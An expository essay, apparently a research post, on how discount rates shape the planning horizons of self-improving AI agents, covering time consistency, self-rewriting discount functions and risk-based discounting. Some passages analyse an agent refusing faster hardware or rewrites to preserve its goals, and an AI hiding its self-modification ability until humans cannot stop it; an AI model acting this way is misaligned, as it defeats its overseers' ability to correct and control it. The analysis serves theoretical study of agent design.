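2. His first lesson costs 74 units, made up of the fee of 50 and the 24 he would have gained by playing.
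3. The lesson turns 0.48 losses a week into wins. Each is worth 2 units, so he gains 0.96 units a week forever.
4. At a discount rate of r per week, that gain is worth about 0.96/r today. It exceeds 74 only if r is below about 1.3%.

A discount rate of 1.3% a week halves the weight of an outcome in about a year, so even a very impatient player would take the first lesson. Later lessons are less worthwhile because he has fewer losses left to turn into wins, and he gives up more by spending a week away because he wins more often. After n lessons, the next one adds 0.96 × 0.99^n units a week, and he gives up 170 − 96 × 0.99^n units to take it.

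| Discount rate per week | Lessons he takes | Games he then wins |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 60% |
| 1% | 12 | 65% |
| 0.1% | 182 | 94% |
| 0.01% | 403 | 99% |
| 0 | He never stops | He never plays again |

The rate of 0.1% a week is close to γ = 0.95 per year. At this rate the player can spend three and a half years on lessons, so a discount rate that makes an agent neglect the next century may hardly interfere with its self-improvement.

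With no discounting, each lesson has a finite cost and an infinite return, so the player always takes another. He pays 50 units a week forever and never plays the games he was studying for. Hutter describes an agent that keeps postponing a reward because a later one would be slightly larger, and observes that "Immortal agents are lazy". He also warns that letting γ approach 1 does not reliably solve the problem, because the limiting policy can perform very poorly. A designer who relies on exponential discounting must choose some γ below 1 in advance, and Hutter asks how to make that choice.

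Suppose the player is a program, and more computing power lets it study a thousand times as fast for a thousandth of the fee. The first lesson costs 0.074 units and pays for itself in about half a day. At a discount rate of 0.1% a week, the program takes 860 lessons in six days and afterwards loses about one game in 14,000. Even at 2% a week, which previously ruled out the first lesson, it takes about 560. If greater capability reduces the resources needed for further improvement, a fixed discount rate will restrain self-improvement less and less.

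Perplexed also asked whether changes in the player's skill could justify discounting without a terminal preference for the present. In this version, the player has a small stroke every six months that turns 5% of his wins into losses, and an insight every year that turns 10% of his losses into wins. Perplexed guessed that these changes would not justify it, but had not done the calculation.

If he wins a share w of his games now, he will expect to win 0.9 × 0.95² × w + 0.1, or about 0.81w + 0.1, a year later. Two players with different skills will therefore both drift towards winning about half their games, and the gap between them will shrink by 19% a year. The benefit of a lesson fades at the same rate, so the total return on the first lesson is now finite, about 240 units, even for a player with no terminal discounting. The player therefore has an instrumental reason to discount the return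 on lessons, although Perplexed was right that his ordinary winnings give no reason to discount, because they continue at a steady level.

### Growth that outpaces the discount rate

The limit in the asteroid example depends on a ceiling on each year's utility. Suppose instead that an agent settles space in every direction at a constant speed and values each year in proportion to the volume it has settled. Year t's value is then proportional to t³ before discounting and to t³ × e^(−ρt) after it. The discounted value peaks at t = 3/ρ, or 60 years at ρ = 0.05. After that, the discount factor e^(−ρt) falls faster than the volume grows. By year 1,000 the volume is about 4,600 times what it was in year 60, but the year's discounted value is about 2 × 10^−17 of the peak.

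Phil Goetz made this argument in 2011 in *Rationalists don't care about the future*. He imagined settlers leaving the centre of the Milky Way at the speed of light. He treated the galaxy as a flat disc, so the number of stars reached after t years is roughly 120t², and their discounted value peaks at t = 2/ρ. He based his discount rate on investment returns, assuming that investments double in value every ten years. That makes ρ about 0.069 and puts the peak at 29 years.

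Goetz calculated that the years after the first ten held only 3.3% of the total value. A commenter called Dreaded_Anomaly corrected him, finding that the first ten years hold 3.3% and the later years 96.7%. Goetz doubted this because the weight given to each year halves every ten years. But the number of stars grows so quickly at first that later years are worth more despite their lower weight.

Even with the correction, the distant future contributes almost none of the total value. Half the value still falls within the first 39 years and 99% within 121 years, by which time the settlers have travelled 121 light-years through a galaxy 50,000 light-years in radius. The years after the thousandth contribute about 2 × 10^−27 of the total.

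Goetz concluded that an agent of this kind need not consider expanding beyond Earth, and that the eventual extinction of all life on a single planet would barely affect its calculations. He saw this as a reason not to give such an agent control of the universe. He acknowledged that an AI that cared fully about the future would also be dangerous, because it might kill most people on Earth if they threatened its plans during a risky transition.

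Goetz's claim about expansion is too strong. Consider a star 4 light-years away that would yield one unit of utility a year forever once settled. At his discount rate, it is worth about 11 units today, so the agent should send a ship if doing so sacrifices less utility than that. A star 100 light-years away is worth only 0.014 units. But the settlers who reach the nearer star will discount from their own present, and the next star may again be only 4 light-years away. An agent that cares little about what happens a century from now could therefore fill the galaxy in short hops, each worth more than the utility it sacrifices. It would neglect projects with no early return, such as a single voyage to a distant galaxy.

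Growth can also outpace the discount rate. If yearly utility grows at 7% and the agent discounts at 5%, discounted value rises by about 2% a year for as long as the growth lasts. Suppose it lasts 1,000 years and utility then stays at its final level. About 90% of the total value lies beyond year 900, so the agent has reason to plan about a millennium ahead. Without growth, the same discount rate would put almost all the value within the first century.

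Goetz did not expect such growth, because physics limits how much an agent can do with a given amount of matter and how quickly it can reach more. Carl Shulman suggested that physics might have a loophole, such as the creation of new universes, and Goetz added this to his list of exceptions. The loophole could matter to the agent even if the agent thought it unlikely. In the example above, a one-in-a-million chance of 1,000 years of growth is still worth about 1,700 times as much as a certain, constant stream at today's level.

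Shulman did not want such remote possibilities to influence him so strongly. He thought discounting was a poor way to represent a limited concern for distant people, because he did not care whether they lived 5 years from now or a billion. He cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's discussion of why discounting fails to prevent large sacrifices for the future when growth is uncertain. A designer who wants a firm limit on the decision horizon therefore needs a ceiling on utility as well as a discount rate.

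Goetz's choice of rate is also questionable. Investors discount future money because money they have now can be invested and grow. Another commenter, Steve Rayhawk, pointed out in the discussion of *Rationalists don't care about the future* that such discounting is instrumental and lasts only as long as the opportunities behind it. Goetz himself says physics will eventually end exponential growth. If a designer copied today's rate into an AI's terminal preferences, the AI would keep discounting at that rate after the reason for it had gone.

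### Discounting by steps or by seconds

For the most extreme figures, Goetz also assumed that the settlers discount by subjective time, or time as they experience it. If they think 100 times as fast as people do now, ten subjective years pass in about 37 days, and an outcome's weight halves in that time. All but 2 × 10^−27 of the total value then falls within the first ten calendar years. The star 4 light-years away has a weight of about 10^−12, so even a trip that short is no longer worthwhile. Goetz considered a thousandfold increase in speed a conservative estimate.

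*Subjective relativity time dilation and divergence*, another LessWrong post from 2011, also imagined very fast minds losing interest in space. A mind running a million times as fast as a human brain would live through a subjective year roughly every 30 seconds. To that mind, light would seem to travel at 300 metres per second, about the speed of a jet airliner, and a message to a distant computer would take a subjective day or two. The post argued that spending resources on faster computers at home would bring better returns than spending them on a space voyage, and that each increase in speed would widen the gap.

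If such a mind also discounted at 5% per subjective year, the weight it gave an outcome would halve with roughly every seven minutes of delay, so an outcome a day away would have a weight of about 10^−61. One commenter rejected the idea that fast thinking makes an agent impatient in this way, arguing that a machine's natural discount rate depends on how long it expects to last and how far ahead it can predict. The post's author agreed and had not meant to tie the discount rate to subjective time. The author added that faster thinking would make investments in computers seem to pay off just as slowly as investments in space, so this delay was not the core of the argument against expansion.

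Other commenters observed that an AI could wait. One compared this to sleeping for a few milliseconds while a bullet crossed the room. Another said a mind that lived a million times longer might be patient enough to make up for its speed. Several thought one agent interested in expansion would be enough to settle space, whatever the others preferred.

The same issue arises in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, because programmers usually apply γ once per step. If γ is 0.9999, the weight on a reward falls to about 37% after a delay of 10,000 steps. This delay, called the time constant, is 2.8 hours if the agent takes one step a second. If faster hardware lets the agent take a thousand steps a second, the time constant falls to 10 seconds, so the agent's horizon shrinks in real time as it becomes more capable, even though nobody has changed γ.

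Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, distinguish algorithmic time, which counts steps, from physical time, which counts seconds. They use a discount factor of γ^δt for each step, where γ is the factor per second and δt is the length of a step in seconds, and multiply each reward rate by δt. The horizon in seconds then stays almost the same at any speed. For the agent above, the factor at a thousand steps a second should be 0.9999^0.001, or about 0.9999999.

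*An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a smaller mismatch in the usual formula, which gives full weight to the first reward even though it arrives one step later. Multiplying the total by γ corrects this. When steps have a fixed length, the correction scales every plan's value equally, so it doesn't change which plan is best, but it may matter when γ varies.

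Correcting γ isn't enough to make a fast agent competent. Tallec and colleagues found that two standard learning methods failed when steps became very short, even with γ corrected. Both methods estimate the total reward that will follow each action. As steps get shorter, a single action has less effect on that total, and estimation errors eventually hide the differences between actions. The researchers' alternative method learns those differences separately, on a suitable scale, and was substantially more robust in their tests.

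A designer can make an agent discount rewards by computing step or by physical time, but an agent that preserves its goals will keep the method it has. Suppose an agent takes one step a second, has terminal goals that include a discount factor γ of 0.9999 per step, and expects a reward in an hour. The reward is 3,600 steps away and has a weight of 0.70. If the agent speeds itself up a thousandfold, the reward will be 3.6 million steps away and have a weight of about 10^−157. The agent judges this change by its current preferences and finds it very bad, so it has reason to refuse the faster hardware.

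An agent that discounts per step could also accept the hardware and switch itself off until the reward arrives, which would reduce the wait to a few steps. Shulman made the same point in reply to Goetz, arguing that a mind that discounts by subjective time should go into storage while others settle the galaxy, if storage stops its subjective time. An agent that discounts per second gains nothing by switching itself off, because the reward is an hour away whether it is running or not.

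## An agent that can rewrite a discount function that is not exponential

An agent that discounts at a constant rate per year never disagrees with its earlier plans merely because time has passed, so the passing of time gives it no reason to edit the rate. Under most other discount functions, an agent's ranking of two outcomes can change as they draw nearer. An agent that foresees this and can edit its own code has a reason to rewrite the function before its ranking changes. The rewrite may shorten or lengthen its horizon, depending on the function.

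### A preference that reverses

Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, give the example of an agent that weights money due in t days by 1/(1 + t), the simplest form of hyperbolic discounting. On Monday, the agent knows that on Tuesday it will have to choose between $16 that day and $30 on Wednesday.

| Day of judging | Value of $16 on Tuesday | Value of $30 on Wednesday | Preference |
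|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 16 × 1/2 = 8 | 30 × 1/3 = 10 | Wait for the $30 |
| Tuesday | 16 × 1 = 16 | 30 × 1/2 = 15 | Take the $16 |

The agent has learned nothing new between the two days. Many people choose the same way. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) cites research in which people preferred $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but preferred $100 today to $110 tomorrow.

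The preference reverses because the ratio between the two days' weights changes. On Monday, a dollar on Wednesday counts for two-thirds as much as a dollar on Tuesday. On Tuesday, it counts for only half as much. The smaller sum is 53% of the larger, which is between a half and two-thirds, so the agent prefers the larger sum on Monday and the smaller one on Tuesday. Under exponential discounting, the ratio is γ on both days, so no pair of sums can produce a reversal.

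Miller and Yampolskiy point out that such an agent is still rational in the economist's sense, because at every moment its preferences are complete and transitive and it acts on them. It disagrees with its later self much as two people with different tastes disagree. They also expect the problem to be common in artificial general intelligence (AGI). They think a utility function that emerged unpredictably from an AGI's code would almost certainly be inconsistent, since most ways of discounting are, but they don't show how likely each possible function is to emerge. More concretely, they argue that an AGI that took its preferences from people might also take on their inconsistency.

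### Which discount functions are consistent

Lattimore and Hutter found the general condition. They let an agent have a separate list of weights for each date on which it makes a choice. Write d(k, t) for the weight that the agent gives, at step k, to a reward at step t. The agent is time-consistent if and only if, for every k, there is a positive number α(k) such that

d(k, t) = α(k) × d(1, t) for all t ≥ k

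A later list may therefore scale all the remaining weights up or down together, but it may not change their proportions.

The theorem assumes that time runs in steps, that the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations, and that each reward lies between 0 and 1. If the discount weights don't have a finite sum, the theorem covers only environments whose later rewards shrink fast enough for a best plan to exist. "Time-consistent" here means that the plans the agent makes at different times agree in every environment the theorem covers, so an agent can fail the condition and still never face a choice that makes it change its plan.

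Multiplying every weight by the same positive number can't change which plan is best, which proves one half of the result. For the other half, suppose the ratio between two weights differs from one date to another. An agent offered two rewards whose ratio lies between those two values, like the $16 and the $30, would then reverse its choice.

Exponential weights are still the only weights that pass if the weights depend only on delay. Weights tied to calendar dates also pass, with α(k) = 1, because they never change.

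Goetz overlooked this when commenters on *Rationalists don't care about the future* questioned his use of exponential discounting. He answered that every alternative was provably inconsistent, and that choosing one would mean teaching an AI to be irrational. One commenter replied that the proof applies only to agents that keep recalculating their weights from the present. An agent that can modify itself might stop doing this and weight outcomes by a fixed schedule instead.

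Small departures from the consistency condition do little harm. *General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) shows that the loss from changing plans, judged at the start, is at most the sum of the differences between successive lists of weights. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.95 saves computing power by ignoring rewards more than 200 steps ahead. Its weights are, strictly speaking, inconsistent, but by this bound it loses less than a thousandth of one step's maximum reward.

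### A window that stops moving

A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2008 post described an agent whose weights depart much further from the condition. It gives full weight to benefits within a year from now, half weight to those between one and 100 years from now, and none to later ones. The commenter argued that if this agent can modify itself, it will want to replace "now" in this rule with the date of the rewrite.

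For example, suppose that in year 10 the agent will choose between 10 units of utility at once and 15 units two years later.

1. In year 0, both rewards lie in the half-weight period, so they are worth 5 and 7.5. The agent wants to wait for the larger one.
2. It predicts that in year 10 it will give the immediate reward full weight and the later one half weight. The values will then be 10 and 7.5, and it will take the smaller reward.
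3. If it fixes its weights to the calendar in year 0, it will still give both rewards half weight in year 10, and it will wait.
4. By its present weights, the rewrite gains 2.5 units. It makes the change if that costs less.

The rewrite preserves the agent's present preferences, as the argument for goal preservation would predict, but it also fixes the end of the agent's planning horizon at year 100. The agent looks 50 years ahead in year 50 and one year ahead in year 99, whereas without the rewrite it would always have looked 100 years ahead. Near the end, it will use up any resource for a slight gain because it sees no value in having anything left over. After year 100, it has no reason to prefer one action to another.

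Suppose an asteroid will strike in year 150. The original agent would begin to care about the collision in year 50, but the rewritten agent never would. This difference doesn't affect the agent's decision to rewrite itself in year 0, because at that point it gives no weight to year 150. The agent also won't undo the change later, because fixing its weights to the calendar makes it time-consistent, and it judges every later change by those same weights.

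The last date the agent cares about depends on when it makes the change. If it first learns to edit its code in year 30, it cares about nothing after year 130. An agent that improves itself quickly may therefore end up with an earlier cutoff than one that improves slowly.

Designers could try to keep moving the date themselves. *Continually-adjusted discounted preferences* proposes that they repeatedly cut off an agent's utility function at the present, shrink the weights it gives to the past, and compensate it for any utility it loses through the change. This is meant to stop a discounting agent from searching for a time machine. The same kind of compensation might persuade the rewritten agent to accept a new 100-year window every year, and the designers would then be setting its horizon.

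### A fixed function whose horizon grows

Fixing the weights to the calendar can also have the opposite effect. A commenter on Goetz's post observed that people care more about themselves than about future generations, but hardly more about people 100 generations away than 101. People who could bind their successors would favour their own generation and require everyone afterwards to care much more about the long term.

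Suppose each generation gives itself a weight of 1 and every later generation a weight of 1/2. The second generation will then give itself twice as much weight as each later one, unless the first can fix the weights permanently. In that case, the second must treat itself and all its successors equally, because the first gave them all a weight of 1/2.

The lengthening is easier to measure with a smooth function. Let an agent give each date a weight of (1 + t)^(−2), where t is the number of years since its starting date, and never change these weights. The total weight of everything after age a is

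∫ from a to ∞ of (1 + t)^(−2) dt = 1/(1 + a)

At age a, half of the remaining weight falls within the next 1 + a years, the time it takes 1 + t to double. If every year brings the same utility, half of the agent's remaining value lies within the next year at age 0, the next 11 years at age 10 and the next 101 years at age 100. The table compares this agent with the others.

| Age | Exponential, γ = 0.95 | 100-year window, not rewritten | 100-year window, rewritten at age 0 | (1 + t)^(−2), fixed at age 0 |
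|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5 years | 49.5 years | 49.5 years | 1 year |
| 10 | 13.5 years | 49.5 years | 45 years | 11 years |
| 50 | 13.5 years | 49.5 years | 25 years | 51 years |
| 100 | 13.5 years | 49.5 years | No value left | 101 years |

The power-law agent becomes more patient without changing its preferences. At age 0, a one-year delay removes 75% of an outcome's weight. At age 10 it removes 16%, and at age 100 about 2%. The young agent already agrees with these later trade-offs, because it gives years 100 and 101 almost the same small weight. The agent therefore has no reason to edit the function at any age.

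Tyler assumed that discounting built into terminal preferences would stay as steep as the designers had made it. That is true of a constant rate but not of every fixed function. This agent's horizon lengthens as time passes, regardless of its abilities. Even if it becomes a million times more capable in its first week, half of its remaining value will still lie within about a year. After a century, half will lie within the next 101 years, even if the agent has learned nothing.

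An agent could arrive at these weights by rewriting itself. Suppose it began by applying (1 + t)^(−2) to delays from the present, so that half of its value always lay within the next year. If it then rewrote itself to measure t from the date of the rewrite, its horizon would start growing by a year every year. Self-modification therefore lengthens this agent's horizon but shortens that of the agent with the 100-year window, although both rewrite themselves for the same reason.

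### The horizon of an ideal agent

Hutter had to choose a planning horizon for AIXI, his model of an ideal agent. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, AIXI begins with a probability for every computable environment, giving exponentially higher probabilities to simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. No computer can carry out the full calculation. The model ignores the usual limits on computing power, but it still doesn't determine how far ahead AIXI should look. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter calls the horizon the model's only significant arbitrary choice.

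The table gives the half-value horizon for several ways of weighting the reward at step k. It is based on the comparison in *General Discounting versus Average Reward* and adds a moving window.

| Weighting | Half-value horizon at step k | Time-consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights until a known last step m | Half the remaining steps | Yes |
| Equal weights for the next h steps | Always h/2 | No |
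| γ^k | Constant | Yes |
| 1/(k(k + 1)) | k | Yes |
| k^(−1−ε), with ε > 0 | About (2^(1/ε) − 1) × k | Yes |
| 1/(k ln² k) | About k² | Yes |

Planning up to a known last step is correct if the agent really will stop then, but usually nobody knows the date, because people decide how long to run a system partly by how well it performs. Exponential weights avoid a last step but still require a choice of γ. Raising γ as the agent grows older doesn't solve the problem, because an agent can't do this consistently, as Hutter notes. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* treats such an agent, whose aim changes at every step, as a player in a game against its own future selves.

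If the horizon is proportional to the agent's age, the designer doesn't have to choose a time scale in advance. Hutter had already found this attractive in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, where he remarked that people aged k years rarely plan more than about k years ahead, but he was uncomfortable with limiting an ideal agent's horizon from the start. The designer must also still choose ε. The horizon equals the agent's age when ε = 1, but is about 1,000 times that age when ε = 0.1.

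This kind of horizon also recovers after an agent speeds up. Suppose an agent measures its age in computing steps, runs for a year, and then becomes a thousand times faster. Its horizon is still the number of steps it used to take in a year, which it now completes in less than nine hours. After another year at the new speed, its age in steps is about 1,000 times greater, and its horizon is back to about a year of calendar time. With a constant γ per step, the horizon would have stayed a thousand times shorter in calendar time.

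A growing horizon can also help an agent learn better. According to Lattimore and Hutter, an exponential discounter playing a row of slot machines with unknown odds eventually has no incentive to keep testing them, because the benefit of knowing more would come too late to matter. It may settle permanently on an inferior machine. Under certain conditions, a more far-sighted discount function keeps the agent exploring enough for its average loss per play to shrink towards zero.

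Hutter preferred a weight of 2^(−K(k)), where K(k) is the length of the shortest program that produces the number k. The resulting horizon grows faster than any computable function. He liked its flexibility, since whoever sets the rewards can make the agent more impatient by capping later rewards more tightly. Lattimore and Hutter report a related view that an agent needs no discount function, because the environment's rewards can express any preference for early results. They add that a separate discount function lets the agent's controller directly adjust how short-sighted the agent is.

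With an infinite horizon, even AIXI may postpone its rewards forever. In one of Hutter's examples, an agent is rewarded only for holidays, and it earns l days of holiday by working √l days in a row. If it will live for 110 days, it works for 10 and rests for 100. If it will live for 10,100 days, it works for 100 before its first day off. If it will live forever, it never stops working. Hutter was unsure whether the choice among finite horizons would matter much once they were very long, or whether it would become a central problem for AI planning.

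### Whether the agent must rewrite itself

Miller and Yampolskiy give an example of a rewrite for the agent that reverses its choice on Tuesday. The agent replaces 1/(1 + t) with 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the time since the rewrite. If it does this on Monday, m will be 1 on Tuesday. The $16 will then be worth 16/2 = 8 and the $30 will be worth 30/3 = 10, so the agent will wait as it had planned.

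Omohundro allowed that an agent might change its utility function to influence how other agents behave. Miller and Yampolskiy add that it might do so to influence its own later selves, which will want different things. In *A hypothesis concerning discounting*, abramdemski likewise expects that a hyperbolic discounter that can modify itself perfectly would fix its discount curve to a specific point in time. He suspects that people do something similar as they mature, by feeling bound to plans they have already made.

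The agent must first notice the problem. Economists call people naive if they don't foresee such changes of mind. A naive person plays video games today, sincerely intends to clean the room tomorrow, and forms the same intention again the next day. A sophisticated person, who foresees the change, might clean half the room today or promise to pay a roommate $1,000 if the room is still dirty tomorrow. An AI that can rewrite itself but has a poor model of its own future choices could behave like the naive person.

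Even a sophisticated agent may leave its discount function alone. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that its creators might lock the utility function to keep the agent aligned with human needs, which would also lock in the inconsistency. The agent might dislike changing its preferences more than it values the gain. It might also wait, as an AI that planned to escape human control could hide its ability to modify itself until humans could no longer stop it. An AI racing to claim distant resources might not want to take even a few nanoseconds for the rewrite, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying some of those resources out of reach. Waiting only postpones the rewrite, but for the agent with a 100-year window, each year of waiting also makes the last date in that window a year later.

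The agent could also bind its later self by weakening it, either by reducing its intelligence or resources or by corrupting its information. The later self would know that its predecessor had been in a better position to decide, and might follow the old plan rather than risk a bad decision. A self-improving AI would then have a reason to make itself less capable. Miller and Yampolskiy recognise that this strategy is dangerous, and that it fails if the later self will face too many situations for the earlier one to plan for.

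A rewritten agent also needs a clock. Under relativity, less time passes for a fast-moving traveller or near a black hole. Miller and Yampolskiy imagine an AGI that sends a copy of itself to another solar system. Less time has passed for the copy when it returns, so its m is smaller and it may prefer different trade-offs from the original. The AGI could avoid most of this problem by tying its discount function to one clock, such as one on Earth, but it would still have to know what that clock read. A LessWrong commenter made the same point about agents with time limits in general: they can only estimate the current time from what they have observed. If the power-law agent is 10 years old but believes it is 100, it will plan about 101 years ahead instead of 11.

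The rewrite may also lock in the wrong preferences. *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model* describes an agent that discounts some rewards steeply and others gently, so nearby temptations keep disrupting its long-term plans. The most obvious remedy is to freeze its reward function at one moment, but according to the post, none of the obvious remedies is ideal. Suppose the agent discounts pleasure by a factor of 0.5 per day and achievement by a factor of 0.99. If it freezes both sets of weights today, then in 30 days pleasure will have a weight of about one-billionth and achievement a weight of 0.74. By then the agent will be patient, but it will care almost nothing about pleasure.

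### Bargains between successive selves

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that an agent with non-exponential discounting must wage war on its future selves. It might pay a dollar in 2008 to get option A in 2011 instead of option B in 2010, then pay another dollar in 2009 to switch back. One commenter replied that having different goals doesn't force successive selves to fight, any more than it forces two people to. They can strike bargains or make commitments that a third party enforces. In Yudkowsky's example, the 2008 self should keep its dollar because it can foresee that the 2009 self will reverse the choice.

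Lattimore and Hutter analyse this as a game with one player for each step. The agent works backwards from what its later selves will choose. In one of their examples, it can take a reward of 4 immediately or move on and leave the next decision to its second self. The first self weights the three steps 2, 1 and 2, and the second self weights the last two steps 3 and 1.

| Rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3 | Value to the first self | Value to the second self |
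|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0 | 8 | No choice to make |
| 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

The first self prefers the third sequence. But it knows that if it moves on, the second self will choose the second sequence, so it takes the 4 and gets a value of 8. If it could fix its weights first, it would get 9. The rewrite is therefore worth one unit. If rewriting itself would lose the agent more than that, it does better to plan around its second self.

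*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) attributes time inconsistency to bad planning, in which an agent wrongly predicts its own actions. The first self in this game predicts correctly, so it won't unexpectedly abandon its plan. It still disagrees with its second self about what would be best, and better planning can't remove that disagreement.

An agent can avoid the worst outcomes by planning around what its later selves will do. In the stopping problem with payoffs of t/(t + 1), an agent that always looks the same distance ahead never collects anything. For an agent that looks only two steps ahead but takes its future changes of mind into account, Lattimore and Hutter find two stable policies, which are to collect at odd-numbered steps or at even-numbered ones. The first self chooses between them because it moves first, so it waits one step and the next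 self collects 2/3.

They prove that at least one stable policy exists under the conditions of their theorem, but there may be several that yield different rewards. There is no clear way to choose among them, which they consider another reason to give agents time-consistent weights from the start. Chess programs that search to a fixed depth also have inconsistent weights, but this seldom causes serious trouble because few games reward endless postponement.

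An agent that bargains with its later selves keeps discounting from the current moment. In year 99, the agent with the 100-year window would still care about the next 100 years, whereas the version that had rewritten itself would care only about the one year left in its original window.

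## An agent that works out how much to discount from its own circumstances

An agent that rewrites its discount function does so because the function is part of what it values. Tyler wanted a machine whose values included no discount function. It would discount later outcomes only as a means to its goals, working out how much from its own situation and revising the answer whenever that situation changed.

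Suppose this agent faces the earlier choice between a quick project worth 10 units of utility this year and a slow one worth 100 units in 60 years. If the agent has about a 5% chance of being destroyed each year, it has only about a 5% chance of surviving the 60 years to collect the 100 units. The slow project is then worth about 5 units, so the agent takes the quick one. If it moves somewhere safer and its yearly risk falls to 0.1%, the slow project is worth about 94 units, so the agent chooses the slow one.

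The agent with a terminal γ of 0.95 refused a rewrite that would have led to the same switch, but Tyler's agent has no reason to resist. Its old weight was an estimate of a risk, so correcting the estimate helps the agent achieve its existing goals.

### Discounting for the risk of destruction

Let h be the hazard rate. The agent survives a short interval dt with probability 1 − h·dt, and multiplying these probabilities over t years gives e^(−ht). An outcome the agent must be alive to enjoy therefore has weight e^(−ht), and a constant stream of 1 unit a year is worth 1/h, which is also the agent's average remaining lifetime in years. Cutting h from 0.05 to 0.001 raises that lifetime from 20 years to 1,000.

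If the risk changes over time, the exponent is the sum of the yearly risks. An agent that expects a risk of 5% for ten years and 0.1% afterwards gives an outcome in year 100 a weight of e^(−0.59), or 0.55. If it expected the risk to stay at 5%, the weight would be 0.007. The agent therefore has reason to prepare for the next century as soon as it expects to become safer, even if that may be years away.

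Which hazards an agent should discount for depends on what it wants. Perplexed's go player stops winning games when he dies, so he should discount for the chance of his own death. An agent that wants a village to have clean water should discount a well that runs without the agent's help only for the chance that the well fails. If the agent must repair the well every year, it should also discount for the chance that it is destroyed itself. One agent can therefore need several discount rates at once.

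The agent's choices also affect how likely it is to survive, and Perplexed agreed that a fixed discount rate fails even as an approximation in that case. Suppose an agent gains 1 unit of utility a year and could cut its yearly risk of not surviving from 5% to 0.1% by accepting less. Without terminal discounting, it would give up as much as 98% of its yearly utility, because 0.02 units a year for an average of 1,000 years is worth as much as 1 unit a year for an average of 20. With a terminal discount rate of 5% added to the risk, it would give up at most 49%. Tyler's design therefore makes an agent value its own safety far more than terminal discounting would, provided that it must survive to get what it wants.

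An agent rarely knows its hazard rate exactly. Suppose its beliefs about h follow an exponential distribution with mean k, so that higher rates are less likely. Averaging e^(−ht) over this distribution gives

1/(1 + kt)

This is a hyperbolic curve. With k = 0.05, an outcome in year 100 has a weight of 0.17, compared with 0.007 for an agent certain that its risk is 5%. At long delays, most of the weight comes from the possibility that the risk is very low.

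Surviving is evidence of low risk, so after s years the agent's estimate of its average hazard falls from k to k/(1 + ks). An initial estimate of 5% a year falls to 2.5% after 20 years and to 0.8% after 100. The delay at which the agent gives an outcome half its full weight grows from 20 years to 40 and then to 120, even if the agent has become no safer.

Although the curve is hyperbolic, this agent does not reverse its plans. After s years, it multiplies its original weight for every remaining date by the same factor, 1 + ks, which Lattimore and Hutter's condition for time consistency allows. One LessWrong commenter used this kind of reasoning to explain why people are more patient when choosing between one bottle of wine in 30 days and two in 31 than between one today and two tomorrow. On this account, people expect a month without mishap to lower their estimate of the risk. That can explain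 their patience about the later pair, but not why they would switch to the single bottle on day 30, because by then they should have lowered the estimate.

*Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) gives a similar rule for reinforcement learning. Its agent combines several discount factors γ_i with starting weights w_i, and after t steps the weights should be proportional to w_i·γ_i^t. If each γ_i is a possible yearly chance of survival, γ_i^t is the chance of surviving t years, and the rule matches how an agent should update its beliefs about which γ_i is correct. An agent that starts undecided between 0.95 and 0.999 will be about 93% confident in 0.999 after surviving 50 years.

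### Discounting because forecasts are noisy

An agent that is certain to survive may still respond weakly to distant events because it can't judge how good or bad they will be. The economists Gabaix and Laibson (2022), in *Myopia and Discounting*, show that this can make a perfectly patient agent look like a hyperbolic discounter. Their basic model works as follows:

1. The agent knows what events of a given kind are usually like. Their utilities follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ_u².
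2. It simulates one such event t years ahead. The result s equals the true utility u plus random noise, whose variance grows in proportion to the delay and is σ²t.
3. It combines the simulation with its general knowledge, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. The simulation's share is (1/σ²t)/(1/σ²t + 1/σ_u²), which simplifies to 1/(1 + αt), where α = σ²/σ_u².
4. Its estimate is therefore μ + (s − μ)/(1 + αt).

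If events of this kind are worth nothing on average (μ = 0), the agent's average estimate of an event worth u is u/(1 + αt). The constant α is the ratio of the noise in a one-year forecast to the real variation between events, so it falls as forecasts improve.

| Noise ratio α | Weight at 1 year | Weight at 10 years | Weight at 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
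| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

Gabaix and Laibson note that averaging n simulations divides the variance of the noise by n. Running ten times as many simulations would therefore move an agent down one row of the table and multiply its half-weight delay by ten. In the earlier model of forecasting, a thousandfold fall in computing costs only added a fixed number of years.

The faster extension depends on errors that are independent and grow linearly. If every simulation uses the same faulty model, averaging won't remove the fault. If the variance grows exponentially, as small errors in a weather forecast do at first, the apparent discounting can be exponential too. Gabaix and Laibson call the assumptions this requires "heroic", but they may suit a chaotic system better than everyday human choices. Under those assumptions, if an agent starts with an apparent γ of 0.95, a thousandfold increase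 in simulations would extend the half-weight delay from 13.5 years to about 135, and a further thousandfold increase would add only another 135.

Noise pulls the agent's estimates towards the usual value, μ, which need not be zero. Suppose μ = 1 and α = 0.1. Ten years ahead, the agent will on average value an event worth 3 at 2, an event worth 0.5 at 0.75, and an event worth −1 at zero. The event worth 0.5 looks better the further away it is, which is the opposite of discounting. Beyond ten years, the harmful event worth −1 looks mildly good.

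In Gabaix and Laibson's example, a driver sees a pothole in the distance. Swerving now has a utility of −2 and hitting this pothole −4. Hitting a pothole has an average utility of −1, with a variance of 1, and the noise at that distance has a variance of 9. The driver's average estimate is −1 + (−4 + 1)/10 = −1.3, so she usually drives on and hits it. She cares about the damage as much as she would if it were immediate, and a better view of the road would make her swerve. By contrast, the agent with a terminal γ of 0.95 might not deflect its asteroid even with a perfect forecast.

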